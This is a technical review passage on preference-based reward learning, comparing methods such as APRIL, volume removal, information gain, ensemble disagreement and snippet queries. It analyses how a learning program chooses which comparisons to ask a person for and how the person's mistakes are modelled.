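Akrour and colleagues name the growth in the number of clusters as the method's main limitation. Halving ε roughly doubles the number of clusters for each independent way the readings can vary, so the number grows about eightfold with three such ways and about a thousandfold with ten. Large clusters can group situations that the expert would judge differently. Small clusters each appear in fewer runs, so there is less evidence for their weights. Akrour and colleagues propose using finer clusters only where necessary.

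### Features chosen by a designer

In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues taught a program to balance a pole on a cart. The state consists of the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing. They covered the range of possible states with nine Gaussians, or bell-shaped bumps. Each feature measures how close the state is to the center of one bump at each step and adds this up over the run, with later steps counting less.

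A simulated user preferred whichever run kept the pole up longer, and the program needed an average of only two answers to solve the task. It gave the highest weight to the bump nearest the balanced position. Because that bump was already close to the right answer, the program had little left to learn from the user. But it also relied on 33,000 recorded steps to estimate how the cart and pole move.

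A grid world with 25 squares took about 30 interactions, even though it looks simpler. Akrour and colleagues blame the features, which recorded the time spent on each square but not which squares were next to each other. Learning that one square was good therefore did not change its neighbors' scores. In the pole task, by contrast, a state close to several bumps contributes to several features at once.

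*Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013) put much more knowledge into the features. The researchers taught a Baxter robot to move groceries at a checkout, and labeled each object with properties such as heavy, fragile or sharp. Whenever the carried object passed near or above another, the program recorded the distance between them in three directions and whether the other object was directly below. Each pair of properties had its own weights, so the robot could learn not to carry heavy things over fragile ones without a separate rule for every product.

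Another 75 features described the movement itself, including the posture of the arm, the tilt of the object and its distance from nearby surfaces. The program calculated most of them separately for each third of the path, and it used frequency spectra to detect shaking. Users gave feedback by choosing a better path from a list or by moving the robot's arm to correct one point. The program then added the features of the improved path to its weights and subtracted those of the path it had proposed.

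Jain and colleagues compared the rankings with an expert's ratings of 1,300 paths. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the learned utility averaged 0.89 for its top choice over 20 rounds of feedback, compared with 0.57 for a planner with hand-written preferences. With only the features for the movement of the carried object, it still averaged 0.86. Five people not involved in the research then trained the robot on ten tasks. They gave about five pieces of feedback per task, which took on average five and a half minutes, and rated their own results at about 3.8 out of 5.

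These were real users, unlike the simulated experts in the other experiments, and the results support the claim that a few answers are enough when the features are good. But the method assumed complete knowledge of the robot's surroundings, so a person or another program had to specify, for example, that an egg carton is fragile.

Researchers still use linear utilities. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) defends them on the grounds that the features can be as complex as necessary. This is correct, but the features must then capture whatever a weighted sum of simpler features can't. Suppose a robot should divide its time equally between two rooms, and the only features are the fractions of time spent in each. If one room has a higher weight, the robot scores highest by staying there. If the weights are equal, every split gets the same score. No choice of weights makes the equal split score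 highest, but adding the smaller of the two fractions as a third feature would make this possible.

### Lost order and raw pixels

Time fractions do not record when anything happened. Suppose the robot from the wall example makes a third run. It reaches the goal early, stays there for 40% of the run, then drives away and finishes against the wall. Its features could be (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the same as those of run B. If B finished at the goal, the owner may well prefer it, but no weights can give two identical lists different scores. The constraint becomes 0 ≥ 1 − ξ, so the slack is at least 1 and her answer has no effect on the weights.

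In a run of H steps, each step adds 1/H to the fraction for its cluster, so the fractions don't record the order of the steps. If all runs have the same length, a linear utility over these fractions is equivalent to giving each step a fixed reward that depends on its cluster, even though the expert judges the run as a whole. The maze expert, for example, ranked unsuccessful runs by their closest approach to the target. That ranking depends on a single moment in each run, so the fitted utility could reproduce it only indirectly, by favoring situations that were common in runs that came close.

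Discounting, as in the pole task, restores some information about time. But because it gives more weight to early steps, it would favor the robot that reached the goal early and then left. Jain and colleagues use separate features for each third of a path, which preserves a rough order. These features would distinguish a run that ends at the goal from one that ends at the wall, but a designer has to decide in advance that this distinction matters.

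Sensor clusters also do not work for video games. Christiano and colleagues' reward-learning program for Atari games took in four successive images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, at each step. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break colored blocks. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a slight movement of the ball can change one pixel from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Under the 2011 distance rule, that alone puts the new image far from the old one, so the program would create a huge number of clusters, most of which it would rarely see again. Raising ε above 1 would put every image in the same cluster. Averaging the difference over all the pixels would reduce the effect of any single pixel, but the ball covers so few pixels that its position would barely affect the distance.

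A linear utility over pixels would also fail, because the same bright pixel may belong to the ball in one image and to a block in another, so its contribution to the utility should depend on the pixels around it. A designer could instead supply the positions of the ball and paddle, but would need new features for each game. Christiano and colleagues used no hand-engineered features for Atari.

Christiano and colleagues note that the true reward in each of the standard simulated robot tasks was a second-degree polynomial, a weighted sum of the inputs, their squares and their pairwise products. A simpler way of learning the reward would have worked for those tasks, but the researchers used a neural network so that the same method could handle tasks with more complicated rewards.

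## Choosing which comparison to ask for

When a program gets only a few dozen answers, the choice of questions matters a great deal. If the program can already predict with 90% confidence which of two runs a person will prefer, the person's answer provides less than half a bit of information on average. At 99% confidence, the answer provides less than a tenth of a bit, so ten such answers provide less information than one that the program cannot predict at all.

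Whole trajectories also meant that each answer took more of the expert's time. Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on a mountain car task in which a demonstration could last 1,000 steps. In their 2014 work, a program learned to ride a simulated bicycle, with demonstrations of up to 30,000 steps. The expert gave only one judgment per demonstration. A complete run of the 2014 program, by comparison, took less than a minute of computing on most of the test problems, so it made sense to let the program consider many possible demonstrations before taking up any of the expert's time.

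### An accurate utility or a good policy

Active querying can serve two goals. One is to learn the person's utility accurately, and the ideal question for this eliminates half of the remaining possibilities whichever answer the person gives. The other is to find a good policy quickly. Akrour and colleagues explicitly pursued the second goal, and wanted an accurate utility only as a means to a competent policy.

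Learning an accurate utility and finding a good policy can call for different questions. Suppose the corridor robot shows its owner two runs that both end far from the dock, one stuck against the left wall and one against the right. Her answer might reveal which outcome she dislikes more. An accurate utility has to include this preference, but the preference is irrelevant if the robot can reach the dock without touching either wall.

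The 2011 method addressed the second goal with its novelty bonus, a rule of thumb that favored any run unlike the earlier ones. A robot spinning on the spot for the first time got the bonus as easily as a robot entering an unexplored room, even if nothing in the expert's answers suggested she might like spinning.

### Expected utility of selection

In APRIL, Akrour and colleagues replaced the bonus with the *expected utility of selection*, a criterion that Viappiani and Boutilier had studied in 2010 for recommendation systems. A customer who sees two items takes the one she likes better, so the value of showing her both is the value of the item she picks, which may be much higher than the average value of the two.

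APRIL applies this to a new demonstration A and the best earlier one, B. Instead of relying on the single set of weights that RankSVM returns, the criterion considers every set of weights consistent with the expert's answers so far. For each set, it takes the utility of whichever run is better, and then it averages:

EUS(A) = average over w of max(w · u(A), w · u(B))

Suppose the two features of a run are the fractions of time the robot spends in two rooms. The owner may care only about the first room, about both equally, or only about the second, and the program considers these three possibilities equally likely. The best run so far divides the time equally, and there are two candidates for the next demonstration:

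| Possible weights | Utility of current best (0.5, 0.5) | Utility of candidate (0.6, 0.4) | Utility of candidate (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected utility of selection | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.667 |

All three runs have the same average utility, so the average does not favor any of them. Counting the possibilities that each answer would eliminate does not help either, because each candidate wins under one set of weights, loses under another and ties under the third. The expected utility of selection separates the candidates because it takes into account that the robot can keep the old run if the owner dislikes the new one. The program therefore shows her (1, 0), which could be twice as good as the current best.

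This also removes the need for a separate novelty bonus. Some weights consistent with the expert's answers give a very high value to a situation the robot has never been in, and others give it a very low value. The high values raise a candidate's score, but the low ones cannot reduce it below the value of keeping the current best.

Ideally, the program would judge each question by the best behavior it could find after getting the answer, which might be neither of the two runs it showed. Calculating this for every possible question would be far slower. Viappiani and Boutilier proved that it isn't necessary if the person makes no mistakes, because the highest expected utility of selection that any pair can reach then equals the highest value by this stricter measure.

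### How APRIL approximated it

With many features, no program can average over all the possible weights exactly. APRIL solves two RankSVM problems for each candidate instead. In one, it adds the constraint that the expert prefers A, and in the other, the constraint that she prefers B. This gives two sets of weights, w⁺ and w⁻, each standing in for all the weights that fit that answer. The score is

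w⁺ · u(A) / F(w⁺) + w⁻ · u(B) / F(w⁻)

where F is the quantity that RankSVM minimizes. A high F means that an answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, so Akrour and colleagues used 1/F as a rough stand-in for the answer's probability. If chance affects a policy's runs, APRIL averages the score over several of them.

With no earlier answers, the scores for the two candidates above are 0.04 for (0.6, 0.4) and 1 for (1, 0), so the approximation picks the same run, though for a somewhat different reason. By symmetry, both answers are equally likely for either candidate, and using a probability of one half for each would produce a tie. The scores differ because F is 25 for the first candidate and 1 for the second, which is farther from the current best. Here 1/F acts more as a reward for showing a clearly different run than as a probability.

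Akrour and colleagues first tested the score on an artificial problem. They drew a hidden set of weights at random, along with 1,000 random points to stand for trajectories. In each round the program picked a point, and a simulated expert compared it with the best one so far. Over 101 runs, the approximation did about as well on average as an estimate that used 10,000 sampled weights and took much more computation. But choosing points at random caught up as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100. Another rule was to pick the point with the largest single feature, without using the expert's answers. It did surprisingly well in the early rounds when there were few dimensions, but worse as the number of dimensions grew.

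These results raise doubts about using the method on robots, its intended purpose. Its advantage over choosing comparisons at random was already shrinking as the artificial problems gained features, and the robots of 2011 had up to 1,000 features, ten times as many as the largest of those problems.

### What APRIL achieved

The main experiments compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from an expert's demonstration of the task. APRIL received only the expert's comparisons, and Akrour and colleagues wanted to know how many comparisons would make up for the missing demonstration.

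The answer was about 15 on both tasks, again averaged over 101 runs. In the 12-month cancer treatment problem, inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in its second round of computation. Akrour and colleagues suggest that this was easy because the demonstrated patient spends much of the year with no tumor and no toxicity, so the algorithm gives that state the highest weight. On the mountain car task, the algorithm needed seven rounds. A run ends when the car reaches the hilltop, so the goal never appears among the features, and the algorithm must infer it from the other states. A standard evolution strategy with no learned utility did not catch up on either task within the number of comparisons tested.

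Fifteen yes-or-no answers are very few for policies with 37 and 397 parameters, but the experiments do not show how much choosing the questions well reduced the number needed. Neither experiment compared APRIL with a version that picked its demonstrations at random or used the 2011 novelty bonus. The evolution strategy lacked both the learned utility and the new criterion, so the lack of either could explain its failure.

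### Allowing for the person's mistakes

APRIL treated every answer as correct. Two years later, in *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues pointed out that people are more likely to make mistakes when they watch long demonstrations, and they allowed for wrong answers in their model.

Suppose that, by the user's true utility, run A is better than run B by an amount z (a negative z means that B is better). If the difference is larger than some threshold δ, the user always answers correctly. Below the threshold, she prefers A with probability

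(δ + z) / 2δ

With a threshold of 1 and a difference of 0.5, for example, she is right 75% of the time. With no difference, she guesses. If the difference is large enough, she never makes a mistake, unlike in the Bradley–Terry model.

The program does not know δ, which may also change as the user gets tired or changes her mind. It therefore assumes that δ takes a new value for each answer, anywhere between 0 and a maximum M. A single fixed threshold would have been simpler, but then one unusually bad mistake could rule out the user's real utility for good. Averaging over the possible thresholds gives the probability that she prefers A:

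½ + (z / 2M)(1 + ln(M / |z|)) when |z| is less than M

A higher M means a less competent user. For a difference of 0.1, she is wrong 12% of the time if M is 0.25 and 33% of the time if M is 1.

The program uses this formula to update its probability distribution over the weights after each answer, but it chooses the next demonstration as if the answer will be correct. Akrour and colleagues proved that this assumption changes the expected utility of selection by at most about M/20. The effect is largest when the difference between the runs is moderate, large enough for a wrong answer to matter but small enough for one to be likely.

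To find a demonstration, the program draws one set of weights from its current probability distribution over them and computes the best policy for those weights. It then computes what the average weights would be if the user preferred that policy's run to the best so far, and finds the best policy for that average. Repeating this second step never lowers the expected utility of selection. The program stops after fewer than ten repetitions, starts again from other weights, and keeps the best result of ten attempts.

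This also worked with larger policies. A bicycle controller with 210 weights took about 15 comparisons when the simulated user made few mistakes. Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimeters tall, learned to reach a target position in 10 comparisons with 13 possible states and in 24 comparisons with 20 states.

### Underestimating the user

Akrour and colleagues then tested what happens when the program misjudges the user. In the 25-square grid world, they gave the simulated user a value of M and had the program assume either the same value or a higher one. They averaged the results over 21 runs.

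The quality of the policy depended mainly on the user's actual competence. Surprisingly, the more the program underestimated the user, the more mistakes she made, whatever her actual competence. A program that gives her answers little weight learns slowly from them, so it keeps showing her poor runs. These are all about equally bad and therefore hard to compare, so she makes more mistakes, which slow the learning further. If the program gives a competent user's answers more weight, it soon shows her runs with clearer differences.

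Akrour and colleagues concluded that a good start matters because the first demonstrations are the hardest to tell apart. They never tested a program that overestimated its user, so the experiment does not show that trusting the user is always safer. The effect also did not appear in the pole-balancing task, where two comparisons were enough whatever the program assumed. The simulated user made mistakes only because the runs were close in utility. A real person might also lose patience with a robot that keeps showing her useless behavior, which would strengthen the effect, but the simulation did not include this.

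### Volume removal

In July 2017, a month after Christiano and colleagues published their system, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues presented a criterion for the other goal, an accurate utility, in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They wanted to learn how a person would like a car to drive, which may differ from how she drives.

The utility was again a weighted sum of features, this time five that the researchers designed: staying on the road, staying in the lane, keeping up speed, pointing along the road and avoiding the other car. Sadigh's thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), explains the method in detail. The program starts by treating all sets of weights up to a fixed overall size as equally likely. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each set of weights by the chance that someone with those weights would have given that answer. The resulting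 drop in total probability is the volume removed. Before asking, the program looks for the question that will remove the most volume even if the person gives the answer that removes less.

The program also generates its questions from scratch, adjusting the starting positions, the other car's movements and the two alternative maneuvers until it finds the best question. The questions can therefore cover situations that rarely occur in recorded driving, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

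In theory, choosing questions greedily, one at a time, removes at least 95% as much volume as the best possible strategy if the method asks three times as many questions. The proof ignores errors from sampling and from imperfect searches for the best question. In simulation, the learned weights approached the true ones faster than when the program picked the driving situation at random or chose from a fixed set of questions.

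Sadigh also had people answer ten questions each. They tended to prefer driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered weights. But most people's learned weights were very similar, so the study did not show that the method could adapt to individual tastes. Sadigh attributes the similarity to the features and the simulator.

### Questions that are too hard to answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identified a flaw in volume removal. With two options, the volumes removed by the two possible answers add up to 1, so the question with the best worst case removes half whichever answer the person gives. Showing the same trajectory twice does this because the program cannot predict the answer, but the criterion does not account for the person having to guess. Bıyık and colleagues say volume removal works in practice because the search usually gets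 stuck on another question before finding this one.

Even when the two trajectories differ, they can be too similar to tell apart. If a robot is learning how fast a person wants it to move, from 0 to 10 meters per second, the person might have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1.

Bıyık and colleagues proposed maximizing *information gain* instead. This is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the person's weights. The second term measures how hard the question is for the person. Applying both criteria to the two-room example, with the Bradley–Terry model for the answers, shows the difference:

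| Run shown next to (0.5, 0.5) | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the same run | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.001 bits |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.029 bits |

In simulations, information gain led to significantly fewer wrong answers than volume removal, and slightly fewer than random questions. Bıyık and colleagues then tested both criteria with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion, without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on every task. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior learned from those questions.

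Like the 2014 finding on mistakes, this shows that the choice of question affects the quality of the answer as well as its value. This evidence is stronger because it comes from people.

### Disagreement among reward models

Information gain and the expected utility of selection both average over many possible sets of weights. This is practical for a weighted sum of a few features, but very hard for a neural network with many thousands of weights. Christiano and colleagues used a cruder method in 2017. They trained an *ensemble* of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers collected so far. They then drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

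If the three models estimate the chance that a person prefers the first clip at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the variance is high and the program is likely to choose the pair. If all three predict 0.5, the variance is zero and the program skips the pair. The rule therefore avoids the identical clips that make volume removal fail. But it doesn't measure whether the answer will help the agent. For example, the models' predictions may differ about a fall that the agent is about to stop making anyway.

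Christiano and colleagues tested the rule by replacing it with random choice, using simulated answers to 700 comparisons on each robot task and 5,500 on each Atari game. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made performance worse. They called the rule a crude approximation. They wrote that a program should ideally estimate the value of each answer, citing APRIL as an example, but left this to future work.

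"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" does not explain why choosing the pairs of clips its models disagreed on most did harm. Three models may be too few to measure uncertainty well, or the pairs they disagree on may be unrepresentative of what the agent usually does. Confused judges cannot be the cause, because the simulated answers always matched the true reward. Human judges would add a further risk, since they may also find those pairs hard to compare.

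### Did cheap clips make the choice less important?

The cost of asking for comparisons had changed. Christiano and colleagues estimated that answering 5,000 questions took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari game cost about $25. A selection rule that halved the number of questions would have saved about $18. In APRIL's setting, the same rule would have spared an expert from watching dozens of long demonstrations.

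According to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), active methods can be very slow because the program has to update its estimate of the person's preferences and search for a new question after every answer. The paper proposes choosing several questions at once, although each may be slightly less informative. This also lets several people answer at the same time.

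Recent experiments mostly find that random choice is competitive with more selective methods. *LEMUR* (2026), which presents a method for learning from several teachers with conflicting preferences, includes a test much like the one from 2017. The number and length of the segments stayed fixed, and the program either chose pairs at random or took the most uncertain ones from a pool ten times as large. Choosing by uncertainty brought a modest gain, but random choice achieved most of the possible return. The amount of behavior each question covered mattered much more than which segments the program chose.

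Work on language models, where people or other models compare two written responses instead of two clips, suggests the same. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a rule that first selects prompts on which the model is uncertain and then filters the response pairs by the difference in their estimated rewards. It found that random selection was hard to beat. One likely reason is that a well-trained model's own responses are already varied and relevant, which leaves a selection rule little to improve.

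Selection can also do worse than random choice when the method serves the wrong goal. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested two methods designed to find the best option through repeated comparisons. They found high-quality responses, but both responses in a pair tended to be good, so there was little difference to learn from. Models trained on these pairs did worse than models trained on random ones. Two methods that looked for a clear gap in quality did better than random choice. Favoring good runs made sense for APRIL because its search was meant to find a good run, but collecting training data requires pairs that differ in quality.

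Choosing questions carefully may still help with neural networks. Zhou and Bıyık (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, argue that asking a person thousands of questions is often impractical, and that the main obstacle to asking fewer is the difficulty of measuring a large network's uncertainty. Their method tracks uncertainty along only a few of the directions in which the network's weights can vary. The program can then sample as many plausible reward models as needed without training each one separately, which makes it practical again to choose questions by information gain. On simulated control tasks, the method needed no more answers than four established alternatives and ran much faster. If disagreement among three networks failed in 2017 because it measured uncertainty badly, better measurements like these should help.

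Christiano and colleagues drew even their random pairs from the agent's behavior at each stage of training, so the questions kept up as that behavior changed. When they asked all the questions at the start instead, the results were poor. APRIL had to decide which policy to show next, but the 2017 system had much less need to make such a choice because ordinary reinforcement learning kept producing new behavior to ask about.

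## Short snippets before deep learning

Wilson and colleagues asked for judgments of pieces of behavior before Christiano and colleagues did. Their 2012 method, from the same year as APRIL, used comparisons of runs as short as ten steps. They objected that preference-based policy learning needs long demonstrations, because a short run gives a poor estimate of the shares of time it uses as features. That method also requires the expert to know how well a whole policy can be expected to perform. Wilson and colleagues wanted the expert to judge only short runs, which they called snippets.

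### The trajectory preference query

Wilson and colleagues called their question a *trajectory preference query*. The program picks a starting state and runs two policies from it for K steps each, and the expert says which run she prefers. K is usually much smaller than the number of steps in the full task. The shared starting state keeps either policy from getting a luckier start, though the 2017 system did not require one. The program needs a simulator that can start the agent in any state.

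In their model, the expert has in mind a target policy that the program cannot see. She prefers the snippet that is closer to what the target policy would have done from the same starting state. The program tries to find this policy directly, without learning a reward or a utility.

To measure how far apart two snippets are, the program goes through them step by step and adds up the differences between their states and between their actions:

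f(1, 2) = Σ (‖s₁ − s₂‖ + ‖a₁ − a₂‖)

Here s and a are the state and action at a given step, written as lists of numbers, and the double bars stand for the straight-line distance between two lists. If chance is involved, the target policy can produce many different snippets from one state, so the program averages the distance over them. With d₁ and d₂ for the average distances of the two snippets from the target, the expert's answer follows a *probit* model:

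P(1 preferred) = Φ((d₂ − d₁) / σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve is less than x. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the expert guesses when the two options are equally good and makes fewer mistakes as the gap between them grows. The value of σ, which Wilson and colleagues set to 1, determines how noisy her answers are.

Suppose the corridor robot starts on tile 3, K is 2, and the target policy is to always roll forward. Forward is +1 and back is −1. The target policy takes the robot through tiles 3, 4 and 5. In one snippet, the robot rolls forward and then back, through tiles 3, 4 and 3. This differs from the target by 2 in the last tile and 2 in the last action, so its distance is 4. In a second snippet, the robot rolls back and then forward, through tiles 3, 2 and 3. This differs by 2 in each of the last two tiles and 2 in the first action, so its distance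 is 6. The expert therefore prefers the first snippet with probability Φ(2), or about 0.98.

Both snippets leave the robot where it started and have a partial return of −2, so an expert who judged by reward would have no preference between them. When runs are short, it helps to judge them by how closely they resemble a target policy instead. For example, when the mountain car backs away from the hilltop to gain momentum, an expert who knows the target policy recognizes the move as correct without seeing how the run ends.

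But this assumes an expert who already knows what the agent should do in each situation, which rules out problems like swarm robotics.

The distance formula compares runs step by step, so a run that does the right thing one step late can differ from the target at every step. Changing the units of speed also changes how often the expert makes a mistake. Wilson and colleagues note that a more sophisticated measure could easily replace the formula.

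### Choosing what to show

The program keeps a probability distribution over possible target policies and updates it after each answer, as Sadigh's program later did with a distribution over weights. No simple formula describes this distribution, so the program draws a large sample of policies from it, using a random search that spends more time in the more probable regions. After the last question, it returns the most probable policy in the sample.

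Wilson and colleagues tried two rules for choosing the next query. Under *query by disagreement*, the program draws a starting state and two policies from its current distribution, then estimates the distance between the policies' snippets. It asks the expert to compare them only if this distance is above a threshold, about 1.64 when σ is 1. Above that threshold, if the snippets involve no randomness and one of the two policies is the target, the expert would pick the target's snippet at least 95% of the time. If no starting state passes after a set number of tries, the program uses the one with the largest disagreement. The rule therefore tends to avoid pairs that are too similar to compare, a problem that Bıyık and colleagues took up again seven years later.

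Under *expected belief change*, the program generates candidate queries and estimates how much the answer to each would change the probabilities it assigns to the policies. It totals the change over all the policies and averages it over the two possible answers. Suppose there are only two possible policies, and they are equally likely. If the expert would choose the first snippet with probability 0.9 when one policy is her target and 0.1 when the other is, either answer shifts the probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, a total change of 0.8. If her chances are 0.6 and 0.4, the total change is only 0.2. The change is zero for two identical snippets, so this rule avoids the flaw of volume removal. Expected belief change took about ten times as much computation as query by disagreement.

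### Four tasks and a simulated expert

Wilson and colleagues compared both rules with random queries on four standard problems:

| Task | Numbers to learn in the policy | Steps per snippet (K) | Benefit of choosing queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, swinging up into a handstand | 12 | 10 | Slight; random queries needed only about 25 |
| Mountain car | 16 | 10 | Large; 50 chosen queries matched more than 500 random ones |
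| Balancing a pole on a cart | 12 | 10 or 20 | Large |
| Balancing a bicycle | 100 | 300 | Slight |

The pole task has two values because the paper gives K as 10 in the text and 20 in the caption to the results. The text and caption also differ on whether the results are averages over 20 or 50 runs. The bicycle snippets contain many more steps because the simulator divides time finely. Three hundred steps are only a few seconds of riding, and the full task lasts 30,000 steps.

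The program learned the target policy on all four tasks, even from random queries. On the mountain car, choosing queries by expected belief change reduced the number needed tenfold. Many different policies for the car behave almost identically, so random pairs were often hard to tell apart, and later queries tended to repeat earlier ones.

The random rule was a weak baseline, however. It drew both policies from the program's initial distribution and made no use of the expert's earlier answers, whereas the random pairs used in 2017 came from the agent's latest behavior. Some of the saving on the mountain car may therefore come from showing the expert better policies rather than from choosing carefully among the questions the current policies could provide.

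In the bicycle task, most starting states lead to a fall that no policy can prevent, so snippets from them look much the same whatever the rider does. Wilson and colleagues avoided this by starting every snippet close to upright, where good and bad balancing are easy to distinguish. Random queries then worked well, but only because the researchers had already done part of the selection by choosing these starting states.

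A program gave all the answers, using a hand-designed target policy for each task and the same distance formula and probit model that the learner assumed. The experiments therefore show that short comparisons can identify a policy when the learner has the right model of the expert. They did not test whether people judge snippets by their resemblance to a target, or whether a person could see the relevant difference in ten steps.

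### Long demonstrations against short ones

Two years later, in "Programming by Feedback," Akrour and colleagues responded that using short demonstrations means assuming that someone knows which starting states are worth showing and that the user can compare parts of a behavior. They also conceded that APRIL's long demonstrations made ranking errors more likely.

The bicycle experiment supports the point about starting states, because the method relied on the researchers' knowledge of when a fall was inevitable. Wilson and colleagues also allowed for simpler methods, such as drawing states evenly from within set limits, so how much knowledge is needed depends on the task.

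Neither group tested the difficulty that the other had raised. The 2014 error model ignored the length of the runs, so even demonstrations of 30,000 steps did not make the simulated user more error-prone. Wilson's simulated expert had a built-in rule for comparing parts of a behavior.

Akrour and colleagues did compare the number of answers each method needed. On the pole task, their program needed about 2, against about 15 by their account for Wilson's. On the bicycle, the figures were about 15 and 20. They counted this as a favorable result, but the comparison looks very different if we count how much behavior the user has to watch:

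| Task | Long demonstrations (2014) | Short snippets (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 2 × 3,000 = 6,000 steps | 15 pairs × 2 × 20 = 600 steps |
| Bicycle | Up to 15 × 30,000 = 450,000 steps | 20 pairs × 2 × 300 = 12,000 steps |

On the pole task, the long demonstrations needed fewer questions than the short snippets but roughly ten times as much footage. This estimate counts one new demonstration per answer, because the 2014 user compared each run with her memory of the best earlier one. Including the first demonstration raises the total for the long demonstrations to 9,000 steps, and if Wilson's snippets were 10 steps long, their total falls to 300. Either change would increase the ratio, but long demonstrations might also have ended early when the pole fell, which would reduce it.

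The bicycle total is a maximum for a similar reason. Akrour and colleagues found that controllers usually either fell within 300 steps or kept the bicycle up until the end. Even so, a single complete ride is two and a half times as long as all of Wilson's snippets combined. The finding also suggests that the first few seconds of a ride would usually have been enough to tell a successful controller from a failed one. A longer run could show how steadily the successful ones rode, which also counted toward the simulated user's utility.

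These figures cannot settle whether long or short demonstrations are better, because the two methods differed in much more than length:

- **The task.** In Wilson's version of the pole problem, the cart also had to stay near the middle, and the state consisted of four numbers instead of two.
- **The standard of success.** The figure of 15 queries is for keeping the pole up for more than 1,400 steps, while the 2014 demonstrations lasted 3,000.
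- **The judge.** Wilson's simulated expert compared each step with a target policy. The 2014 user preferred whichever run lasted longer.
- **Prior information.** Wilson's program had a simulator, while the 2014 program had recorded steps and features that suited the pole task well.

Akrour and colleagues attributed their advantage on the bicycle to what their program learned rather than to longer demonstrations. Their program learned a utility for trajectories, while Wilson's learned the policy's parameters, which meant learning about five times as many numbers. A fair test of length would have varied only the length of the runs and kept the task, the learner and the judge the same.

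### When a fragment decides the verdict

At the end of their 2011 paper, Akrour and colleagues proposed treating an expert's preferences as a *multiple-instance* problem when her verdict on a whole run depends on a fragment of it. In such a problem, a label belongs to a group of items but may be due to only one of them. In APRIL, they suggested a specific technique, multiple-instance ranking, for learning preferences about fragments from judgments of whole runs. They repeated the suggestion in 2014 and added that negative feedback on a long run generally concerns only one or a few parts of it. A program that could identify those parts might ask the user directly whether she disliked, for example, the robot's dancing or its running.

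The technique comes from Bergeron, Zaretzki and colleagues (2008), in *Multiple Instance Ranking*, who developed it for a problem in chemistry. When the body breaks down a drug, an enzyme often removes a hydrogen atom from the molecule. Experiments show which group of equivalent atoms it came from, but not which atom it was. In the terms of the field, each group is a *bag* and each atom an *item*. One bag ranks above another if its best item has the higher score:

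max f(x) over the items in bag 1 > max f(x) over the items in bag 2

For robots, a run would be the bag and its fragments would be the items. Suppose the expert would score run A's three fragments 2, 2 and 2, and run B's 5, 0 and 0. Run A wins 6 to 5 if we add up the scores, but run B wins if we compare only their best fragments.

Fitting such a formula is harder than fitting an ordinary linear utility, because the weights determine which item is best, but fitting them requires already having identified that item. Bergeron and colleagues start by giving every item in the preferred group equal influence. They then find the best weights, use those weights to update each item's influence, and repeat until the influences stop changing. This may not produce the best possible solution. On data from 227 molecules, the method identified the right group within two guesses 70.9% of the time, compared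 with 67.1% for a multiple-instance method that sorted groups into two classes instead of ranking them.

The constraints closely resemble those of RankSVM, which Akrour and colleagues had already used, except in the choice of item. The technique would also have suited their maze experiment, where an unsuccessful run was ranked by its best moment.

The formula suits complaints less well. If the robot crashed in the second fragment of run B, lowering that fragment's score from 0 to −10, the best fragment would still be worth 5 and run B would still win. To represent a user who rejects a run because of one bad moment, the formula would have to compare the worst fragments instead. Some users might react to both the best and worst fragments, which neither version can represent. Akrour and colleagues did not test multiple-instance ranking in any of the three papers.

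### Asking the person to mark the fragment

Two later methods developed related ideas, although neither built on Akrour's work. The more direct one, Cui and Niekum's *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), asks the user which parts of a trajectory are good or bad. Instead of comparing trajectories, she cuts a single one into segments and labels each. Cui and Niekum argued that trajectories are seldom good or bad throughout, and that two trajectories with different faults are hard to compare as wholes. The user still sees each action in context, which she does not when a program asks for the best action in an isolated state.

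The program treats every action in a good segment as one of the best available in that state and every action in a bad segment as inferior. It then assigns more probability to rewards that would explain the labels. In simulated grid worlds, eight-step trajectories needed an average of two cuts. A few marks from the user therefore gave the program eight labels, whereas comparing two such trajectories would have given it one answer.

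To find a useful trajectory to show, the program samples plausible rewards from its current probability distribution over rewards, computes the best behavior for each, and estimates how much it would learn from the user's labels. Cui and Niekum decided against building the trajectory one informative action at a time, because the agent might then move back and forth, which people would find hard to evaluate.

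Cui and Niekum compared the method with one that asked for the best action in each of the eight states where the program was least certain. Over 100 grid worlds, the policies learned from critiques were worse after four rounds but nearly as good after twelve. The critiques did better when they measured progress by the user's effort, counting one cut as equal to one demonstrated action. It is unknown whether people find the two equally easy, since a program that knew the optimal policy supplied all the labels. They left a study with real users for later.

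A critique solves much of the credit assignment problem by having the person do more of the work. To label a segment correctly, she has to know whether each action was the best one available, much as Wilson's expert has to know the target policy. She needs to know less to choose which of two runs she prefers.

### Learning how earlier steps affect later ones

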